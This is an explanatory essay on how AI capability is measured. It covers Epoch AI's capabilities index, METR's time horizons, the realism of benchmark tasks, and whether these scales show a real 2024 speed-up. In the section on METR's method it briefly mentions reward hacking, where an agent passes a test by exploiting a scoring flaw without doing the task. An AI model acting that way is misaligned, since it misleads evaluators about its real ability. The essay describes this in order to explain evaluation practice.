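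A single capability number makes sense only if models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. Epoch AI checked this by comparing how 17 benchmarks rank the models. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was still 0.68 for pairs of benchmarks from different categories.

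Benchmark scores can be highly correlated even when the benchmarks measure different abilities. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, although being taller doesn't improve a child's vocabulary. Similarly, newer models tend to be better at both coding and science, possibly because developers worked on both.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham used principal component analysis to look for a second dimension. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then finds further sums that capture what is left. The first component explained about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed, so it looks like general capability.

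The second component was only borderline significant. Models that rank high on it are good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest-ranking models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 ranked lowest. Burnham had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, so neither component is exact. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding.

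Burnham describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at all kinds of tasks. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

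Both explanations predict that ECI will rise as long as developers keep investing in everything. They make different predictions about tasks that nobody has trained a model to do. A model with a high ECI should do fairly well on those tasks in a deep world, but in a contingent world we can infer much less from its ECI about how it will do on them.

The single number can already hide differences between leading models. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. Lee reports that when GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, it scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but scored 167 in software engineering. A company choosing between them to write code would have picked the weaker one for that job if it had looked only at the general index.

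A high ECI doesn't guarantee good office work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's top two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The single dimension fails more clearly when the scale includes people. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both. In 2026, another group of researchers tried adding human results to a one-dimensional version of the index and had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

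The researchers then built a version with four skills. Each benchmark has its own weight for each skill, and a test-taker's weighted skills are added up before going through the S-shaped curve, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers include nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts. The researchers named the skills after looking at which benchmarks depended on them most:

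| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | graduate-level science, FrontierMath | above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, long coding tasks | about level with a skilled generalist |
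| Legacy question answering | older, mostly saturated tests | unknown, because no frontier model took them |

The models' lead over experts in science is better evidence of knowledge than of research ability. On one chemistry test, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model 81%, but the test covers far more of chemistry than one specialist would remember. The comparison also predates Claude Fable 5.2, so it may understate what frontier models can do now.

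The four-skill version was much better than the one-dimensional version at predicting scores the researchers had held back. But only 6% of the cells in its table of test-takers and benchmarks contained scores, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of skills. To get a consistent set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently, and in those runs the leading models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The evidence that people and AI models don't fit on one scale is strong, and much stronger than the evidence that these four skills are the right ones.

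## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Capability measured in hours of human work is easier to interpret than an ECI score. Anyone who has managed a programmer has some idea of what it means for an AI to fix a bug that would take a person an hour. An ECI of 174 puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of earlier models, but it doesn't describe any job that the model can do.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale like this in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* per task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks like answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI at projects like writing a large piece of software.

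METR's time horizon is a narrower version of the same idea, so a two-hour time horizon does not make a model a two-hour AGI. Ngo gives experts a time limit and asks whether their work is better than the AI's, while METR sets a standard for success and measures how long people take to meet it. Ngo's definition also covers most cognitive tasks, but METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

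The length of a task is a reasonable stand-in for its difficulty because longer tasks give an AI agent more chances to go wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving its error rate to 0.5% would give it the same chance on a 138-step task. Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, and two tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty, so METR estimates the relationship between task length and success from test results.

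### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can score. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, which would take a person from a few seconds to about 30 hours each. Many come from HCAST, a collection that covers machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. In one task, which takes a specialist about eight hours, the agent has to speed up a Python program by making it run on a graphics processor.

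METR then assigns each task a human time, usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, though these times contain sizable errors.

Next, METR tests the AI. Its staff try scaffolds on a small practice set, choose one that suits the model, and run the agent six times on each task in the main set. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process. The staff also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

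METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A higher α means a more capable agent, and β measures how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of time, so going from 1 minute to 2 has the same effect on the left-hand side as going from 4 hours to 8. METR also gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

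The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, where log₂(t) = α / β. The 80% horizon is the point where it crosses 80%, and it is always shorter:

80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(1.39 / β)

GPT-5's original 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted when METR released the result. These two points imply a β of about 0.56, which is enough to draw the rest of the curve:

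| Human time | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Anyone who wants to hand work to an AI without checking it therefore lacks an important measurement. An agent that fails half the time can be very useful if its mistakes are easy to spot, but not if they are damaging and hard to find.

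### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work on its own for two hours. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can write a program in one go and need to look up fewer things. Running for ten hours on a task that a person would finish in ten minutes wouldn't give an agent a ten-hour horizon.

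A system with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. If success depended only on the system and the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

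Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than you would expect from a 50% success rate. If each attempt were an independent coin flip, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks, and more attempts at those probably wouldn't have helped much. A company that knows which kinds of task its model can handle can get a success rate well above 50% by assigning it only those.

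### How fast the horizon has grown

METR published its first results in March 2025. The best models of the time nearly always succeeded at tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about 4 hours. From 2019 to 2025, the longest 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models. METR also switched testing software, but results on the same tasks differed only slightly between the two systems.

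The new suite changed the horizons of models that METR had already measured:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
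| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The older model's horizon is shorter on the new suite and the newer models' horizons are longer, so the trend is steeper. GPT-5's horizon is about 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the original suite and about 61 times as long on the new one. The two models came out 877 days apart, so the doubling time between them falls from 188 days to 148, although neither model changed.

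| Suite and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times |

For models released since 2023, version 1.1 gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days). METR attributes the change mainly to the mix of tasks. It had expanded the suite without a strict selection rule, and the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR considers the new suite better but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

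The starting date matters even more than the suite. Moving it from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time on version 1.1 from 131 days to 89. That could reflect a real acceleration, but the 89-day figure is based on fewer models and a shorter period.

Version 1.1 also soon had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and four of them reliably, so few tasks were left that could show its limits. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit.

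The November 2026 update therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

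The drop in doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 is not good evidence of a new acceleration. The new figure, about 110 days, is inside the confidence interval for version 1.1, which had already shown that new tasks can change the trend by this much. The drop is much better evidence that growth hadn't slowed down by late 2026.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by replacing the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, *f*, which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never goes down:

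ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI system has its own α, but all of them share the same *f*, so the curve shows how human time translates into difficulty for AI in general.

The curve is nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3.

Suppose difficulty rises by 1 unit with each doubling of human time, except in the flat stretch, where it rises by 0.1. A tenfold increase in length is about 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 minutes to 30 would require 0.33 units more ability, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would require 3.3. A model that improved steadily would get through the flat stretch quickly and then appear to slow down.

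To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups by family. They fitted the curve to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted all five. On average, the flexible curve beat a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used to score the predictions. They also built a more elaborate model that estimates each task's difficulty separately, and it also beat the straight-line version on all 12.

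Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. Some of these systems' corrected horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the flexible curve produce nearly the same estimates, because their horizons are well past the flat stretch.

The reanalysis leaves METR's overall trend intact. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled to fit on the same graph, the points were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's graph therefore seems to be a good record of how AI's ability on these tasks has grown, even though some of the minutes on its vertical axis are wrong. The method also can't have produced the growth itself, because it doesn't use the models' release dates.

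The finding is more of a problem for future measurements. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line for tasks that take a person a month. If difficulty flattens again beyond 30 hours, the horizon could rise sharply after a modest improvement in AI, while a steep increase in difficulty would make progress appear to stall. METR could detect either pattern by plotting difficulty against human time whenever it adds longer tasks.

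### Horizons in other domains

A model can have a long horizon for programming and a very short one for other work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng estimated horizons from existing benchmarks. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematical or scientific reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

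The method works well only where the time a task takes people is a good predictor of whether AI succeeds, as it is for METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos. That makes sense, because a person has to watch an hour-long video to answer even an easy question about it. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of paid work.

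When success depends only weakly on task length, β is small and the horizon becomes extremely sensitive to changes in the model's ability. If a model's success rate on tasks of a certain length rises from 50% to 62%, its horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 with GPT-5's β of 0.56, but by a factor of about 30 with a β of 0.1. A large rise in the horizon for some kind of office work might therefore reflect only a small improvement in the model.

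Recent growth may also depend on which skills developers can train most easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding. A model can practice on millions of programming problems without human grading. Choosing a research direction is much harder to train this way, since nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. METR's suite mostly contains tasks a computer can score, so it may overstate how fast AI is improving at other tasks.

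### How realistic the tasks are

Even in software engineering, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. METR rated them on 16 "messiness" factors, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task had 3.2 and none had more than 8. The instructions are clear, a program scores the result, and the agent needs to know little about what happened before the task began. A programmer at a company might have to find out what a colleague meant by a vague request, change code that five other teams depend on, and persuade someone to approve the change.

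METR found that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when people judged the quality of the whole solution instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be so hard to read that no maintainer would accept it. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do a day of an experienced employee's work, let alone automate the job.

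METR has two replies to the criticism. First, its tasks are self-contained because a test that required months of background knowledge would be unfair to both the AI and the people METR hires. Second, Kwa and colleagues found that agents scored lower on the messier tasks but didn't seem to be improving more slowly on them. If real work reduces every model's horizon by the same factor, METR's horizons are too long but its doubling time is still right.

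Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the doubling time is wrong too. He compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their own internal work. For the same models, the METR-style 80% horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the frontier on 1 September, he estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would be about 12 minutes.

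OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. The size of the gap is less certain because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from ECI scores, and any error in that conversion affects the ratios.

Some of the gap may also come from whose time the companies counted. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix issues in METR's own software. If OpenAI's and Google's human times are based on employees who know the code well, the same task would count as much shorter than it would for METR. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times.

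Naam also discusses the complication that some real assignments may be impossible. If 15% of them can't be done by anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would therefore be very short even if it were excellent at everything feasible. METR removes broken tasks from its suite when it finds them.

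The more important claim is that the gap is growing. If it stayed at 33-fold, real work would remain about 18 months behind the benchmark, since 33-fold is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to how quickly AI is taking over real work.

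Four months of data from one company can't settle this. The assignments may also have changed, since employees tend to give a better model harder work. That would hold down the measured success rate even as the model improved, unless task length fully captures the extra difficulty. If OpenAI gave each new model the same set of messy internal tasks, the results would be more convincing than those from METR's tidy tasks or a changing stream of real ones.

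### Whether a month-long task is one task

METR counts something as a long task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 math problems that take an hour each is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system can be a single multi-hour task, because each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

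Cotra asks whether any software task that takes a month is really a single task. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people would be hopeless, because each step depends on the last. Writing a simple browser game takes about a day, and one person would probably still be fastest, since the game's rules, graphics and controls all affect one another. But if the project is an online shop that takes a month to build, one programmer can work on the checkout while another works on the inventory system, and a written plan that divides up the work may even help. Cotra suspects that most very long software projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician who works on one hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough may be an exception.

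If Cotra is right, the horizon could stop being a useful measure just as it reaches the length of real projects. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle software projects of almost any size. Manager agents would divide up the project, other agents would do the pieces, and all of them would keep careful notes. A model with a one-month horizon would then be nearly as capable as one with a one-year horizon.

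There were already hints of this in early 2026. AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), though the results were imperfect. Each would have taken a person weeks or months, while the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. These projects had unusually precise specifications, which made them easier to divide up and check.

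Cotra doubts that this will work for every project. People who work on one part of a large system make better decisions if they understand the whole, and a list of assignments can't convey all of that. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the bigger picture might itself be a two-month task. But AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning and documentation than a human team would tolerate.

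One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task by the calendar time that a large team would need. This measure would separate projects that are long because they contain a lot of work from those that are long because each step has to wait for the last. Suppose one programmer could build the online shop in a month, while a team could do it in 10 days. If the conjecture takes a year however many mathematicians work on it, it is about 12 times as long as the shop when measured by one person's time, but more than 36 times as long when measured by a team's. Team time is also a more natural comparison for an AI system of many agents working together.

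Team times would be harder and more expensive to measure, however. They would depend on the team's size, how well its members knew one another and how good their manager was, and METR would have to keep all of these the same from task to task. If five specialists at $300 an hour worked full-time for two weeks, a single attempt at one task would cost $120,000.

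## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains

The frontier on the ECI has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024, which looks like steady improvement. METR's time horizon, plotted in hours, stays near zero for years and then rises steeply. In August 2026 a critic of both scales argued that the two graphs may show the same progress on different axes, and that neither can show how fast AI capability is growing.

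Several measures suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024. Whether it did depends on whether a point gained in 2025 was worth as much as one gained in 2023.

### Why speed needs equal steps

Suppose the best model scores 40% on a test of 300 math problems one year, 50% the next and 65% the year after. The larger second gain could mean that progress in mathematics sped up, or only that the latest model learned one technique that 45 of the problems share.

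A claim about the speed of progress compares gains at different points on a scale, so it requires an interval scale, on which equal steps are equal gains. Test scores usually support only claims about which system is more able. We can assume that more ability tends to produce a higher score, but we don't know the shape of that relationship. The same increase in score may reflect a larger gain in ability in one part of the range than in another.

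The same reasoning undermines claims that AI is some fraction of the way to AGI. Another critic points out that designers choose which tasks to include and how to weight them, so a 10-point gain near the start may represent much more or less progress than one near the end. Combining benchmarks may not help much if they share biases. Twenty benchmarks that all show one trend could provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. This critic was less concerned about time horizons, because minutes are at least a natural unit.

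Psychologists have argued for decades about whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that his field treats mental traits as quantities because its statistical models assume they are, without testing the assumption. The makers of a classical IQ test rank people by their scores, then assign numbers that make the ranking fit a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because they number people that way. Researchers who link tests for different school years, much as Epoch links benchmarks, have a similar problem, since their choice of method determines whether children seem to learn faster or slower as they get older.

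### Where the ECI gets its intervals

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. In theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend should mean that progress has sped up or slowed down.

These equal steps come from the logistic curve that converts scores into capability. Ho and colleagues chose this curve mainly for simplicity. They expected a model's score to rise roughly in proportion to its capability unless the benchmark was much too easy or much too hard, and the S-shaped curve is a smooth version of that pattern.

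A different curve can change the apparent trend. Suppose the best model scores 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark in three successive years. The units differ between the rows of this table, so only the two gains within a row are comparable:

| Assumed curve | First gain | Second gain | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 23 | 15 | slowing down |
| Logistic, 1 / (1 + e^(−C)) | 1.00 | 1.00 | steady |
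| Lopsided S-curve, e^(−e^(−C)) | 0.79 | 0.90 | speeding up |

The ECI is less fragile than this example, because several benchmarks of different difficulty determine each model's place. The August critic concedes that the choice of curve hardly affects the broad picture. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives nearly the same graph, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. Rank would still be a bad measure of speed, because a company that released 100 small upgrades would seem to make far more progress than one that released the same improvement all at once.

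The assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape matters more. Let F_b be the curve for benchmark *b*, so that a model with capability C should score F_b(C). Now take any function *g* that always increases, and call g(C) the capability instead. We can adjust every benchmark's curve to undo the change:

F_b(C) = F_b(g⁻¹(g(C)))

C and g(C) lead to the same predicted scores, so no amount of score data can show which is the true capability. If C rises in a straight line and *g* is the exponential function, g(C) rises exponentially. Epoch rules out such a rescaling by requiring every curve to be logistic, varying only in position and steepness. The critic sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and long programming jobs should all follow one shape.

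Using only benchmarks with the same slope would give the scale real intervals. A one-point gain in capability would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, much as a 100-point lead in chess ratings means the same odds of winning at any level. But the scale would measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. The odds of winning capture most of what it means to be good at chess, whereas being good at mathematics involves much more than answering test questions.

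### The same data as a line and as a curve

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found a simple relationship:

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line in C is therefore an exponential curve in minutes. Epoch's rule of thumb at the index's launch was that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 was also about 4.3 months.

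The plain share of METR's tasks that a model completes shows the same pattern. These figures are for METR's original suite, from the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

| Model | Average score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 36% | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 53% | 30 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 114 minutes |
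| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 minutes |

The horizon doubles with about every 7 points, so progress that forms a straight line when plotted in points forms an exponential curve when plotted in minutes.

Treating time horizon in minutes as a direct measure of capability leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of about 12 hours. Measured in minutes, that gain was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. On the ECI, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate.

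The critic suggests that the exponential growth in AI's time horizon may reflect how human task times grow more than how AI improves. The time people need grows very quickly as a task gets harder for them, and skilled people are faster by a multiple. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the same issues, but few would call the maintainers 5 to 18 times as capable. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, an AI that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon.

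This doesn't make the logarithm the true scale. Employers pay for work by the hour, so for some purposes twice the hours may be twice the value. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it than the logarithm of the horizon is, because the index uses more data of more varied kinds. Extra data makes the estimates less noisy, but it doesn't determine which curve to use.

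### The apparent speed-up of 2024

In the first of several tests for a speed-up, Epoch fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line beat a straight one 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the criterion. METR's horizon showed a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

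In April 2026, Epoch AI applied a stricter test to four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, including straight lines, exponentials and curves that rise to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following months.

| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| ECI | yes |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | yes |
| Index of several math benchmarks | yes |
| Index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML | no, one straight line fits best |

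For the first three measures, the best predictor was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress jumped to a new speed or has been accelerating all along.

Epoch took the logarithm of the horizon before looking for acceleration. If the researchers had used minutes, a constant doubling time would have counted as acceleration. Using the logarithm is sensible, but it treats each doubling of the horizon as an equal step, and the scores alone don't establish that.

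Reasoning models can't explain the whole bend in the ECI, because the first one came out five months after it. In Epoch AI's later data, the record among non-reasoning models rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 may have been unusually capable for its time, which would make the following year look slow. Its ECI could also be several points too high or too low. But the change could also have come from the benchmarks.

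### Whether newer tests bent the lines

The critic argues that new benchmarks could instead explain why the index is rising faster. Many appeared in 2024, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. If the index gives more weight to those skills just as models get better at them, it will rise faster even if models aren't improving faster overall.

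Such a shift should make the newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, and they do. On average, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that keeps the estimated slopes from becoming extreme. The other measures are also roughly consistent with such a shift. WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope. In the math index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the newer ones.

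METR's suite also combines two kinds of task, since its shortest tasks are single steps and most of the others are multi-step tasks from HCAST. Suppose a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%. If it can't recover from mistakes, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%. In log-odds, which METR's curve uses (the ln(p / (1 − p)) in its formula), the same improvement is a gain of 0.75 on the single step and 1.4 on the long task. Moving from short tasks to long ones could therefore make steady progress look nearly twice as fast.

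There is some direct evidence that one curve doesn't fit both kinds of task. If we edit the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%, even though better performance should not lower the estimate. This happens because the edit makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. If the seam between the two kinds of task explains METR's bend, the ECI and the time horizon don't independently confirm the speed-up, because the same kind of distortion affects both.

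This explanation has weaknesses. Epoch's formula divides by the slope when it converts scores into capability, so a steep slope isn't an error in itself. Steep slopes may also have a harmless cause, since Ho and colleagues explain that the slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark of only graduate-level problems will separate models sharply even if it favors no particular kind of model.

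WeirdML may also show no change of pace because it gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a situation developers haven't focused on in recent training. Epoch adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

The timing of METR's bend is also a problem for the critic, who puts the seam at a score of about 25%. In Epoch's figures, GPT-4 already scored 36% in March 2023, and the best model was at 53% when METR's time horizon began growing faster in October 2024. The two sets of percentages may weight tasks differently, but if they are comparable, the best models passed the seam more than a year too early to explain the bend.

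Smaller and cheaper models reach each level of ability later than frontier models do, so they can help show whether an apparent speed-up is real or comes from a distortion in METR's scale. A distortion would occur at a certain level of ability, whatever the year. If the smaller models' progress also sped up when they reached that level, the scale would be the likely cause. If it sped up at the same time as the frontier models' progress, a change in how developers train models would be more likely.

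For the ECI, researchers could refit the index with other curves, or score each model using only benchmarks older than the model. The critic expects the speed-up to survive the first test and to shrink only slightly in the second. That is a large concession, although neither result would rule out a gradual drift in what the benchmarks measure. Such a drift would not obviously be a mistake, because if reasoning matters more for harder work, an index of general capability should give it more weight at the top of the scale.

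The three measures almost certainly rose faster after 2024 than before. The size of the change is much less certain, and calling it a speed-up in capability requires assuming that the newer and older tests measure the same thing.

### Earning a scale

One reply to the critic is that a scale can be validated by how well it predicts other measures. Ho and colleagues' capability scores predicted the logarithm of the horizon better than single benchmarks, which typically accounted for 62% of its variation. Epoch's rule that 5 points equal one doubling of the horizon has also had a small test on models released later. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 2.5 times as long. This is weak support, since the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is compatible with anything from almost no growth to more than a thirteenfold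 increase.

Predicting scores on another test may only show that the two tests have the same flaws. Predicting results outside the tests would be more convincing. If every 5-point gain on the ECI cut the time staff spent correcting a model's work by a similar proportion, Epoch would have a good reason to treat those gains as equal, at least for that purpose. There is little evidence of this kind so far. When Hong tried the index's top two models on Epoch's own work, neither met the standard for employees.

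Early users of thermometers also couldn't be sure that equal steps on the scale were equal changes in temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly uneven rates, so two thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree in between, and there was no better thermometer to check them against. *Inventing Temperature*, by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how scientists solved this problem by improving their instruments and their theories in turn. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed, but air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed, so he trusted air thermometers. Thermodynamics later gave temperature a definition that didn't depend on any particular substance.

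Epoch could use Regnault's test by splitting its benchmarks into two groups, fitting an index to each, and comparing the sizes of the gaps between models. If only one index showed a speed-up in 2024, the speed-up would be hard to trust. Agreement between the indexes would be less conclusive, because both could drift in the same direction.

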